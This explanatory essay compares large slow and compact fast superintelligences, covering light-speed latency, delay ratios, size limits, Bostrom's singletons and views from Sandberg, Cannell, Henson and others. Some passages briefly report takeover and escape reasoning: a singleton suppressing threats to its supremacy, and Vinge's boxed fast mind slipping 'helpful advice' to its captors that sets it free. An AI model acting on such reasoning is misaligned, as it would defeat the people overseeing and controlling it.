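# Size, speed and the speed of light: whether a large slow superintelligence would beat a small fast one

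## What size, speed and signal delay mean for a mind

A computer can become more powerful by growing larger or by running faster, but beyond a certain point the two conflict. A larger machine holds more memory and does more work at once. But nothing travels faster than light, so its distant parts take longer to exchange results, and the faster those parts run, the more steps they could have completed during the delay. This conflict matters for forecasts of superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, because it affects what shape such a mind would take and how far it could spread.

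One imaginary machine fills a large room and thinks a million times faster than a person. Another is the size of the Earth and thinks at roughly human pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the first kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours). The planet-sized machine would do only a day's thought in a day, but it would have far more room for memory and processors. A sphere with a radius of 6,000 km has about 6 × 10^16 times the volume of one with a radius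 of 15 m, and all of that volume could in principle be used.

Machines of the second kind have been called "Jupiter brains" since the early 1990s, when members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for speculation about future technology, discussed them. Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) is the most detailed early treatment of their physics. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong debated large and small minds in 2010 and 2011, in posts such as *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*. Bostrom's book then gave the debate most of its current terms.

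### Latency, bandwidth and the delay ratio

Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part of a system to another. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Laying a second cable beside the first doubles the bandwidth but doesn't change the latency. Sandberg cites the network engineer David Clark, who said that money can fix a shortage of bandwidth but can't change the speed of light, which limits how far latency can be reduced.

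Bandwidth has physical limits too, though they are very high. Sandberg calculated a maximum of about 1.6 × 10^21 bits per second for a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, one metre apart and running on one watt. In his formula, this maximum falls with the square root of the distance, so a link a million times longer would still carry a thousandth as much, although its latency would be a million times greater.

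Whether a latency is long depends on how much work the parts could do while they wait. The processing cycle is the time one part needs for one basic step of its own work, and the delay ratio is the latency across the system divided by the processing cycle. At a ratio near one, a signal from the far side arrives about when the receiving part has finished a step, so the parts can stay synchronized. At a ratio of a thousand, each part either idles for a thousand steps or continues with information that is a thousand steps old.

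In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg estimated the ratio for two familiar systems. Delays in the human brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the cycle is about 10 milliseconds and the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. A microprocessor's cycle is about one nanosecond, and a signal moving at a tenth of the speed of light crosses the chip in about 0.3 nanoseconds, so the ratio is about 0.3. Both ratios are fairly close to one, even though the chip's cycle is ten million times shorter than the brain's.

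These are order-of-magnitude figures, and they depend on the cycle chosen. In 1999 Sandberg took the neural cycle as one millisecond, the brain's length as 0.1 m and its signal speed as 100 m/s, which gives a ratio of one. He put the microprocessors of the day at 0.01 to 0.001 and remarked that the problem was growing. He also gave the Internet a ratio of about 3, using a length of a thousand kilometres and signals near the speed of light. That figure requires a cycle of about a millisecond, like a neuron's. For a processor with a nanosecond cycle, the same network has a ratio of about three million. We can therefore infer little about delay from a length in kilometres unless we also know how fast the parts run.

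The same arithmetic qualifies a common argument for fast digital minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's book, lists among the advantages of digital hardware that its components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A brain-sized machine with both gains would have a delay ratio five times the brain's, and it would have to shrink to a fifth of the brain's length to match the brain's ratio.

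The faster a mind runs, the longer the same signal delay also seems to it. Light needs 40 milliseconds to cross a planet with a radius of 6,000 km. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that is a wait of about eleven hours, and sending a question and receiving the answer takes most of a day.

### How large a machine can be and stay in step

Sandberg's size limit follows from the delay ratio in two lines. Take a spherical machine of radius R whose signals travel at the speed of light, c. The longest path runs straight through the centre, a distance of 2R, and takes a time of 2R/c. If the parts are to stay in step, this must not exceed the processing cycle t:

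2R/c ≤ t, and therefore R ≤ tc/2.

If a part must send a request and receive a reply within one cycle, the signal travels the distance twice, so the limit halves to tc/4. The table gives both limits for a range of cycle times.

| Processing cycle | Largest radius, one-way signal | Largest radius, with a reply | A process at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm | One step of a microprocessor |
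| 100 nanoseconds | 15 m | 7.5 m | A human-like integration time of 100 ms, sped up a million times |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 75 km | One neural cycle, on Sandberg's 1999 figure |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km | A planet-sized machine taking 25 steps a second |
| 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | 7,500 km | Human-like integration at ordinary speed |

The integration time in the second and last rows is the time a brain takes to combine signals from its regions into one response. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain's cognitive response time at about 100 milliseconds and attributes it to the brain's size and the speed of its signals. A mind a million times faster would respond in 100 nanoseconds. The sizes of the two machines in the opening, a room and a planet, come from these times. Each is about as large as a mind of its speed could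 be if its parts must exchange signals once in every integration time.

In this formula, the cycle time is proportional to the radius, while volume grows with the cube of the radius. Doubling the radius gives a machine eight times the space for hardware but halves its speed as a whole. Its individual parts need not slow down. A planet-sized machine could contain chips as fast as those in a room-sized one, and only work that involves the entire planet would run at 25 steps a second.

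The limits in the table assume that signals travel in a straight line at the full speed of light. At the tenth of light speed that Sandberg assumed for a chip, every radius shrinks tenfold. But the limits are based on the delay between the two parts farthest apart. The average distance between two random points in a sphere of radius R is 36R/35, about half the longest path, so a designer who cared only about the average delay could nearly double the radius.

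### Which cycle counts for a mind

Much of the disagreement over size is about which row of the table applies to a given mind. *Computation Between the Stars* (Centauri Dreams, 2018) includes an argument based on a computer running at 10 gigahertz. Light travels just over an inch between two of its steps, so, according to the argument, thinking entities that need to exchange up-to-date information cannot be much farther apart than that. This assumes that distant parts must exchange information at every step before any can continue. If they need to do so only once every 100 nanoseconds, the same processors take a thousand steps between exchanges, and the permitted distance grows a thousandfold, to about thirty metres.

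The size limit depends on which of the brain's timescales the machine has to match. In a machine running a million times faster than the brain, Sandberg's neural cycle of one millisecond becomes one nanosecond, which limits the machine to about the size of a large beach ball. The brain's integration time of 100 milliseconds becomes 100 nanoseconds, which lets the machine fill a hall. At human speed, Sandberg wrote in 1999, a human-like mind could extend at most 30,000 km before delays began to limit its speed, which is the full width of the sphere in the table's last row. If its distant parts had to keep up with each other at every neural cycle, it could be only 300 km across, about the size of a large asteroid. Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would need to combine information from all its parts, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

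Recent work on consciousness has reached limits of the same form by different reasoning. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) limits the extent of a unified field of experience to the distance light travels in the time within which its contents must cohere. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, that distance is on the order of 10^7 to 10^8 metres, far larger than any system on Earth.

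*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also considers how a system's parts are connected. It assumes that parts contributing to one conscious moment must complete a two-way exchange within a time window θ, using signals no faster than v. If every part must exchange signals directly with every other, the system's diameter cannot exceed vθ/2, which for light signals equals Sandberg's limit with a reply. If every part exchanges signals only with a central hub, the diameter can reach vθ, because no round trip has to span the whole system. Bennett stresses that the bound holds only if the ingredients of a conscious moment must all be present at one instant and must influence each other within the window. Even then, a limit on unified experience would not necessarily limit ability, since a system too large for one conscious moment might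 still prove theorems or design machines very well.

Sandberg's own conclusion in the blog post was similarly conditional. If computing capacity is all that matters, a larger computer is always better. If the parts must stay synchronised, the speed of light sets a maximum size. Most real tasks fall between these cases, and each should have an effective radius, beyond which added hardware loses more work to waiting than it contributes. A machine that exceeds the limit in the table can still function as a set of smaller groups, each synchronised internally, that communicate with one another more slowly. Bennett calls a human–AI hybrid that has outgrown its radius "a bigger committee", and much of the debate is about whether such a committee could outperform a single fast mind.

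### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's third chapter distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). The usual analogy for this last form is the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand times as long to think would presumably still not arrive at calculus.

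The room-sized machine is a speed superintelligence. The planet-sized one is harder to classify. If its regions think independently and pool their results at intervals, it is a collective superintelligence. This is the natural reading for any machine so large that signals take much longer to cross it than its parts take to complete a step. The comparison is therefore mainly between speed and collective superintelligence, although Bostrom's definition doesn't require the members of a collective to be far apart, so a room could also house one.

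A machine's radius and cycle length do not determine how well it reasons, and a small machine with better methods might beat both of the machines described here. Some advocates of size would reply that a larger mind can consider more at once and would therefore think better thoughts, not just more of them. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that the three forms of superintelligence excel at different tasks, but that each could eventually create the others, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. For example, a fast mind in a room could build a planet-sized machine, or the machine could build the mind. The question of which would win is therefore about a particular task or a contest with a deadline, since either could acquire the other's strengths given unlimited time.

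### What a singleton is

How far one superintelligence could spread is a question of control as well as thought. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans.

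A singleton, then, need not be one mind. Bostrom writes that it could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. Even a set of values that all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share could count as the "agency" in his broad sense. The size limit therefore applies much less strictly to a singleton than to a single mind. A singleton's parts do not have to be synchronized at every cycle or integration time, and its domain can be far larger than any sphere in the table.

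Bostrom's definition of a singleton still depends on distance. He allows that many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart for any causal contact, and he does not count a world government on Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. At shorter distances, delay affects how well an agency can prevent threats, as the definition requires. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* notes that a one-way link to distant sensors and actuators delays both an agent's knowledge of the world and its effect on it, but does not slow its internal thinking. An agency on Earth would learn of a threat near Jupiter at least half an hour late, and its response would take at least as long again to arrive. By then, a rival there that thought a million times faster than a human would have had more than a century of subjective time to prepare.

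## The case that the larger machine wins

A planet-sized computer made of modern chips and a room-sized mind running a million times faster than a brain could both out-think any person, so comparing them with humans doesn't show which would win. The larger machine could keep whole libraries in working memory and try millions of approaches to a problem while a person tried one. Anyone who expects it to beat the smaller machine has to show that size provides something speed can't, or provides the same thing with fewer resources.

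### Early statements of the view

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), describes a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. It would design still better machines, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain. He thought the machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of elements working at once, because he put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. A processor a million times faster than a neuron can do the work of at most a million neurons, handling them one at a time. On those numbers, matching the cortex would take 5,000 such processors, or several million if every synapse needs its own calculation.

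Good wasn't certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity on redundancy that a machine with reliable parts wouldn't need. He also thought that a machine would need parallel hardware to find the right statement in its memory quickly, even though the computers of the 1960s could already store as many statements as a person learns in a lifetime (at most ten million). Sandberg reached a similar conclusion from physics in 1999. He wrote that engineers can't make individual processors more powerful forever, so intelligence must eventually rely on parallel systems, and that the brain shows how much slow elements can do together.

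Good's design also partly addresses the problem of delay. He suggested linking artificial neurons by tiny radios with a range much shorter than the machine itself, and adding a large but comparatively slow information store at little extra cost. Most signals in such a machine travel only short distances, so its total width matters less often.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed large computer networks that "wake up" among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents. Its parts would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and could copy and merge pieces of themselves. The mind would grow or shrink to fit the problem. If Vinge was right about that, a superintelligence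 would have no fixed size and could use a planet's hardware for one task and a room's for another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, represented great ability as a large number of thinkers in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). It describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. In a later essay on Read the Sequences, he explained that he used a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades because readers shown a single superintelligence in a box, looking at a webcam, would have asked how it knew what it was seeing. He used the crowd to make extreme ability believable, so the story is weak evidence that he expected a superintelligence to be large.

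### What the extra hardware would do

Of the larger machine's advantages, memory depends least on signal delay. A fast mind that runs out of storage can recompute discarded results but not lost observations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that present AI systems already memorise large parts of the internet and are probably far from the technical limit. This also suggests that a machine the size of a building could store much of what humans have written, so a planet's worth of memory would help only with tasks that need far more than that.

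A larger machine can also test more hypotheses at once. If search is central to intelligence, as Genewein and colleagues put the argument, then more computing power means more search and so more intelligence. They add that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that the important gains have come from searching more efficiently. In a game with thirty possible moves at each turn, for example, looking one turn further ahead takes thirty times the work, so a machine a thousand times larger could look only about two turns further.

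Extra hardware could instead run more minds. Human organisations grow less efficient with size partly because people have limited attention and memory for coordination. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that copies of one AI model can hand over their complete working state, including whole codebases and half-finished derivations, and that thousands of them can explore different branches of a problem at once. Copies can also do different jobs. Genewein and colleagues describe training one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience, running many copies of it while there is demand, and then halting them without permanent loss.

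They estimate that if the trends of the last decade continued for another ten years, developers could run ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the human population. But most of that growth would come from better chips and more efficient algorithms. Investment in more hardware, at the report's rate of 2.5 times a year, would contribute a factor of about 10,000.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky ranked the ways to improve a mind as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", where "size" means a larger brain and "quantity" means more brains. He guessed that researchers with brains four times as large would significantly outperform a group of ordinary researchers four times as numerous, though he admitted to "considerable handwaving". He supported the guess with an argument from computer science, that splitting one processor into ten poorly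 connected parts can't improve its performance on any problem and makes it much worse on many.

This ranking helps the case for a large machine only if the machine works as one mind. A planet-sized machine whose regions rarely communicate is closer to Yudkowsky's ten badly connected parts. Unlike those parts, it would still have far more total hardware than a room-sized machine, but it would lose some of the benefit he attributes to a bigger brain. Since he puts size and speed on the same level, his ranking also gives no reason to prefer a large slow mind to a small fast one.

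### Why speed alone may add little

Vinge made the best-known argument that speed alone is not enough. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed", he wrote, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that strong superhumanity would involve a more profound difference. Yudkowsky made the same point about evolution, noting that the species that dominates the Earth does not have the fastest neurons.

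The sped-up dog shows that speed can't make up for some missing abilities, but not that size can. A billion dogs would presumably not discover calculus either, and Vinge himself allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense also starts with a human-level mind, which can write down its results and build on them. Vinge took even this weak form of superintelligence seriously, arguing that a prisoner whose masters thought a million times more slowly would eventually find "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed it would experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years.

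In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. If an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same, and the difference would show only on an outside clock. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action but has less time to reason about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can reason more about each observation, but new observations arrive more slowly from its point of view. Hutter suspected that an agent can do only so much with a limited amount of information.

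This shortage could be severe for the room-sized mind. At a million times human speed, it would wait more than 2,700 subjective years for the result of a one-day experiment. If progress depends on that result, most of its thinking in the meantime may be of little use. A larger, slower mind would lose less by waiting, and it could use its extra hardware to analyse more experiments in parallel.

However, Hutter's analysis doesn't favour size in general. He expected a faster agent to make more intelligent decisions per unit of real time. If extra computing power only adds individuals to a virtual society, each individual remains as limited as before. The society might become more intelligent, as ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but Hutter saw no clear correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. He also considered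 the possibility that intelligence has an upper bound, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play. Minds at that bound could differ only in speed and available information. If a room-sized machine could get close to the bound, a planet-sized one could reason only slightly better.

### Answers to the objection from latency

The delay across a large machine seems much less serious if the machine thinks at human speed. In a LessWrong discussion in 2010, a defender of very large minds wrote that light takes 22 milliseconds to cross the Earth and called this a minor issue. That is roughly the time light takes to travel one Earth radius. The full diameter takes 42 milliseconds, and a path along the surface to the opposite side takes 67, even in a vacuum. Both times are still shorter than the brain's integration time of about 100 milliseconds, so the defender's argument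 holds for a mind that thinks at human speed.

Another participant in these debates started from the 5 milliseconds a neuron takes to pass on a signal. Light travels about 1,500 km in that time, a little less than the radius of the Moon. A machine the size of the Moon could therefore match the brain's pace if switching took almost no time and no single connection spanned more than about half its diameter. Signals between opposite sides would need a chain of about three connections.

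Bostrom made a similar calculation with a stricter condition, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He required a signal and its reply to pass between any two elements within 10 milliseconds. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, so the brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, a sphere about 60 cm wide. An electronic system could occupy 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the volume of a dwarf planet. That figure corresponds to signals at about 70 percent of light speed. At full light speed, the machine could be 1,500 km wide, less than half the width of the Moon, with a volume of about 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres.

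A 2023 argument relies on a smaller machine. Jacob Cannell had argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, and a critic on LessWrong answered that a superintelligence would simply build a brain the size of a factory. Efficiency would then matter little. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million of them. Even a design a thousand times less efficient would do the work of 50,000 brains. One reply in the same discussion was that the first superintelligence would probably need a factory-sized computer from the start, so the factory would not be a way for it to grow later.

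The table shows how fast machines of these sizes could think if light had to cross them once in every integration time, or once in every one-millisecond neural cycle. Signals are assumed to travel in a straight line at the speed of light.

| Machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Maximum pace, one crossing per integration time | Maximum pace, one crossing per neural cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
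| Factory | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 100,000 times human | 1,000 times human |
| Large industrial site | 3 km | 10 microseconds | 10,000 times human | 100 times human |
| Moon | 3,470 km | 11.6 milliseconds | 9 times human | 0.09 times human |
| Earth | 12,740 km | 42 milliseconds | 2.4 times human | 0.02 times human |

The factory is the best case for size because it could hold an enormous amount of hardware and still think far faster than a person. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that digital minds on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than humans. The estimate allows a thousand sequential transistor operations to reproduce the effect of one neural spike, but leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron spikes. At that speed, a machine 3 km wide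 could exchange signals across its full width once in every integration time.

A large machine can also contain a small one. A planet-sized computer has space for a vast number of room-sized ones, and any of them could run the fast mind while the others worked on something else. If power and cooling allow this, the larger machine can do whatever the smaller one can, and the extra hardware is a disadvantage only if the designer makes the fast part wait for the rest.

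### A definition of superintelligence that favours scale

Genewein and colleagues define an artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must do so across virtually all areas of human activity, and in about a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from winning by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

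This definition favours scale because it counts the output of a whole system, however loosely connected. The report says that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour. If the work divided perfectly, 100,000 expert-level copies running at human speed could match that in one year. A single expert-level mind would have to run 100,000 times faster than a human to do as much in that time, and would have to master every specialism involved.

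The time limit is harder for a slow machine to meet. Suppose the experts needed all ten years because each result depended on the one before. Adding more copies at human speed would not shorten the work, so the system would have to think faster or reach the answer in fewer steps. The room-sized mind, at a million times human speed, could do 100,000 years of thinking in about five weeks.

### Pace and divisible work

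People who expect the larger machine to win therefore assume that roughly human speed is fast enough for steps that involve the whole machine. This is plausible when the competitor is human, or when both machines have to wait for experiments and construction. It is much less plausible in a direct contest with a fast mind, which could think for half a day of subjective time while one signal crossed the planet. The large machine could assign a fast region to respond, but its other regions could contribute little until the exchange was over.

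They also assume that the work divides well. According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Scientific research may fit that description only partly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) examines the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If about 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and the rest is a sequence of insights, each dependent on the last, then speeding up the routine part can make the whole at most ten times faster (an application of Amdahl's law). On this assumed split, the paper predicts that a "country of geniuses", Amodei's phrase for a data centre full of capable AI systems, would work best as a small team of serial thinkers directing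 a massive apparatus that carries out their plans. Most of a planet-sized machine would then belong to the apparatus, and the speed of the small team would limit how quickly the machine made discoveries.

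## The case that the compact, fast machine wins

If a small team of serial thinkers sets the pace of a planet-sized machine, speeding up that team helps more than enlarging the rest of the machine, and a faster team has to be smaller. Jacob Cannell went further, arguing in LessWrong comments in 2010 and posts in 2011 that physics rules out a planet-sized mind because signals would take too long to cross it. He thought a computer ten billion times smaller than a planet would probably be better than a planet-sized one.

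### Why dense connections favour a small machine

Cannell's argument started from the claim that practical algorithms for general intelligence need very high connectivity. His example was reading a nonsensical sentence. In about a second, the brain compares each part of the sentence with a memory of about 10^14 bits, and matching a single concept takes only a few dozen cycles of its slow neurons. It can do this because each synapse, the junction between two neurons, both stores information and computes with it. A conventional computer has separate memory and processor, and a single fetch from a disk takes millions of processing cycles.

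Longer connections also have longer delays and carry less data per second. A processor can reach data on its own chip almost at once. Separate memory chips are slower, disks are much slower than those, and remote computers on the internet are much slower again. A program that must consult all its data before each step is limited by its slowest connection. A planet-wide mind would depend on network links for its ordinary thinking, so Cannell concluded that it could not think as fast as a mind the size of a laptop. He added that a machine's storage grows with its mass while its efficiency falls in proportion to its radius, and he thought whale and elephant brains had stopped growing for a similar reason.

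Distance explains only part of this decline. Light crosses the 10 cm between a processor and its memory in a third of a nanosecond, but a typical memory chip takes tens of nanoseconds to respond. The disks of 2010 took milliseconds, because an arm had to move and a platter had to turn. Better engineering could remove most of those delays from a machine of any size. Cannell proposed an artificial cortex made of memristors, electronic components that store information and compute in the same place, as synapses do. Only the last step, across the network, comes close to the limit set by the speed of light.

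Cannell's premise that intelligence needs dense connections over long distances is harder to settle. When a critic asked whether a planet-sized machine would be slower at sorting, searching or factoring numbers, he replied that many of these tasks would scale badly too, but he did not prove the premise. His figures for the brain are partly evidence against it. He put the traffic between brain regions at about 100 gigabits per second. The bits sent each second are therefore a thousandth of the bits the brain stores, which suggests that most of its work is local.

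At a million times human speed, even this sparse traffic would come to 100 petabits per second, about 12,500 times Cannell's estimate of what all the transatlantic cables could carry in 2011. Engineers could provide that much capacity far more easily inside one building than across an ocean.

The smaller of Cannell's two computers is still 6 km wide if "ten billion times smaller" refers to volume. Light crosses it in 20 microseconds instead of 42 milliseconds, about 2,000 times faster, but it has only one ten-billionth of the hardware. That makes it much worse for work that splits into independent pieces. It does better when the work consists mainly of global exchanges, steps in which distant parts of the computer must exchange data before any of them can continue. Cannell's view was narrower than his remark about physics suggests. He thought huge data centres full of separate AIs made sense,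 and his argument was against a single global brain.

### The subjective speed of light

Light travels about 300,000 km in a second. A mind running a million times faster than a human one experiences a million seconds in that time, so light travels only 300 m in each second the mind experiences, roughly the speed of an airliner. Cannell called this the subjective speed of light.

Light takes 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, a delay that a person barely notices. For a mind running a million times faster, that would be the equivalent of 18.5 hours, and the answer to a question would arrive a day and a half after the mind had asked it. According to Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), optical fibre carries signals at about 70 percent of light speed. At that speed, the one-way trip would take the equivalent of 26 hours.

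| One-way distance | Light delay | At a million times human speed | At a billion times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Far side of the Earth, along the surface | 67 milliseconds | 18.5 hours | 2.1 years |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days | 41 years |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 32 years | 32,000 years |
| A star 10 light-years away | 10 years | 10 million years | 10 billion years |

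For the fast mind, bandwidth shrinks by the same factor. A link of one gigabit per second delivers only one kilobit per subjective second to a mind sped up a million-fold. On Cannell's figures, copying a mind of 10^14 bytes across the Atlantic would have occupied every cable for 100 seconds, which the fast mind would experience as three years. More cables would shorten that wait, but not the 18.5-hour signal delay.

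Cannell thought these delays would make strong singletons, and even global governments, unlikely or impossible if minds ran a billion times faster. He compared the time a long-distance message takes with the brain's cycle of about a millisecond. In early human societies, messengers needed months to cross a continent, so the ratio was above 10^9, and languages and customs drifted apart faster than news could travel. Today's delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds gives a ratio of a few hundred, and he thought cultures had begun to converge. A million-fold speed-up would raise the ratio to about 10^8, and a billion-fold one to about 10^11.

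His own comparison is more favorable to a singleton at the lower figure. He matched a ratio of 10^8 with the Roman Empire and the United States before the Civil War, both of which governed large territories by messenger.

### Henson's undersea communities

Keith Henson, an engineer who took part in the Extropians' early discussions of Jupiter brains, long doubted that a large collection of computers could form a mind. He thought a mind could not "be of one mind" if much of it didn't know the current situation. In an undated article, *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he asked how large a society of fast minds could be. He expected uploads (people whose minds run as software) to compete to think faster, much as traders in electronic markets already pay to be near the exchange.

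Henson assumed that people would tolerate a round-trip delay of two seconds in conversation. That allows them to be 300,000 km apart at human speed, but only 300 m apart at a million times human speed. His typical community is therefore a hollow sphere 300 m wide, deep in the ocean, with its residents in a single layer over the surface. He took the volume of a computer equivalent to a human brain from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and treated it as a 10-cm cube, which gives room for 28 million residents. Each would use 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a biological brain, and a litre of seawater per second would carry away its heat.

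Every tenfold rise in speed makes the sphere ten times narrower and its population a hundred times smaller. A community at 100,000 times human speed could have 2.8 billion residents, while one at 100 million times could have only 2,800. Residents who wanted to talk without delay could transfer their minds to spare computers near each other. Henson suggested keeping about a tenth of the computers empty for this.

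Cooling constrains these populations more than light does. A solid ball 300 m wide would have room for 14 billion of the same computers, all within a subjective second of each other. Henson spread them in a single layer because each needs its own flow of water.

He overstated some of the longer delays. For a mind sped up a million-fold, he put a signal's round trip at three days to the far side of the Earth, two months to the Moon and 2,169 years to the far side of the Earth's orbit. The correct figures are about a day and a half, one month and 63 years. The last correction weakens his case against surrounding the Sun with computers, because he thought two thousand years was a long response time for a single polity. Sixty-three years is still slow, but a government whose members didn't age could plan around it.

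### Compact civilisations and distant resources

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković applied the idea of compactness to whole civilisations. He contrasted an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars, with a "city-state", which stays mostly in its home planetary system and makes better use of what it has. He wrote that expansion beyond some critical size tends to undermine efficiency because of latency, limited bandwidth and noise. Ćirković and Bradbury had already proposed small, highly efficient civilisations in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), as an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of advanced aliens.

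Signal delay plays only a small part in Ćirković's argument. He cites Sandberg's 1999 paper for it in one sentence and relies mainly on motives, costs, ethics and politics. He argues that minds no longer shaped by natural selection would have no inherited urge to fill every niche, and that the remnant of a dead star holds at least ten times as much usable energy as fusion releases during the star's life. He also points to the absence of visible galactic empires, though he admits that this is not conclusive by itself. Civilisations might also stay small because large-scale expansion is unsustainable, as in a model by Haqq-Misra and Baum that the review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) relates to his.

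Ćirković's city-state is also compact only compared with a galaxy. Light takes more than eight hours to travel from one side of Neptune's orbit to the other, and a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience that as about 950 years. A civilisation of this size could contain billions of Henson's communities, but it could not think as one fast mind.

Cannell expected fast minds to turn inward, because the faster a mind thinks, the more it could do in the time a voyage to the stars takes. Readers of his post objected that a mind that lives through a million times as many subjective years might be correspondingly patient, or could switch itself off while it waited. Its willingness to wait might depend on how long it expected to exist rather than on how many thoughts it had in a day. A small machine also has limited storage, so a mind that wanted more memory would eventually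 need more matter.

Several readers made a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on the psychology of a typical fast mind. They argued that if even one group chooses to expand, it will end up with most of the resources, whatever the others prefer. Tim Freeman, replying to Henson, similarly argued that if each undersea community founded more than one offshoot, they would eventually fill the universe with computers, although he expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

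Ćirković expected a compact civilisation to stay interested in the outside world and monitor the galaxy closely with instruments and small probes, as Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad. A fast mind has good reason to keep its core small, but not to leave distant matter alone. It could send out slower machines to collect energy or build more computers, and work on something else until they reported back.

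### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

How far could a designer take compactness? The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that one kilogram of matter could compute. He used a result from quantum mechanics, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which implies that a logical operation with average energy E takes a time of at least πħ/2E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

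2E/πħ operations per second.

If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, its energy would be mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and it could perform at most 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't change this total. A thousand parts that share the energy equally each run a thousand times more slowly than a single part with all of it.

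The number of distinct states the matter can take sets a separate limit on memory. Lloyd estimated this limit at 2.13 × 10^31 bits for a volume of one litre. Each bit could then change about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the 10 cm machine, long enough for each bit to change nearly ten billion times. The delay ratio is therefore about 10^10, so even a machine the size of a laptop would have to do most of its work in parallel, in regions that rarely communicate.

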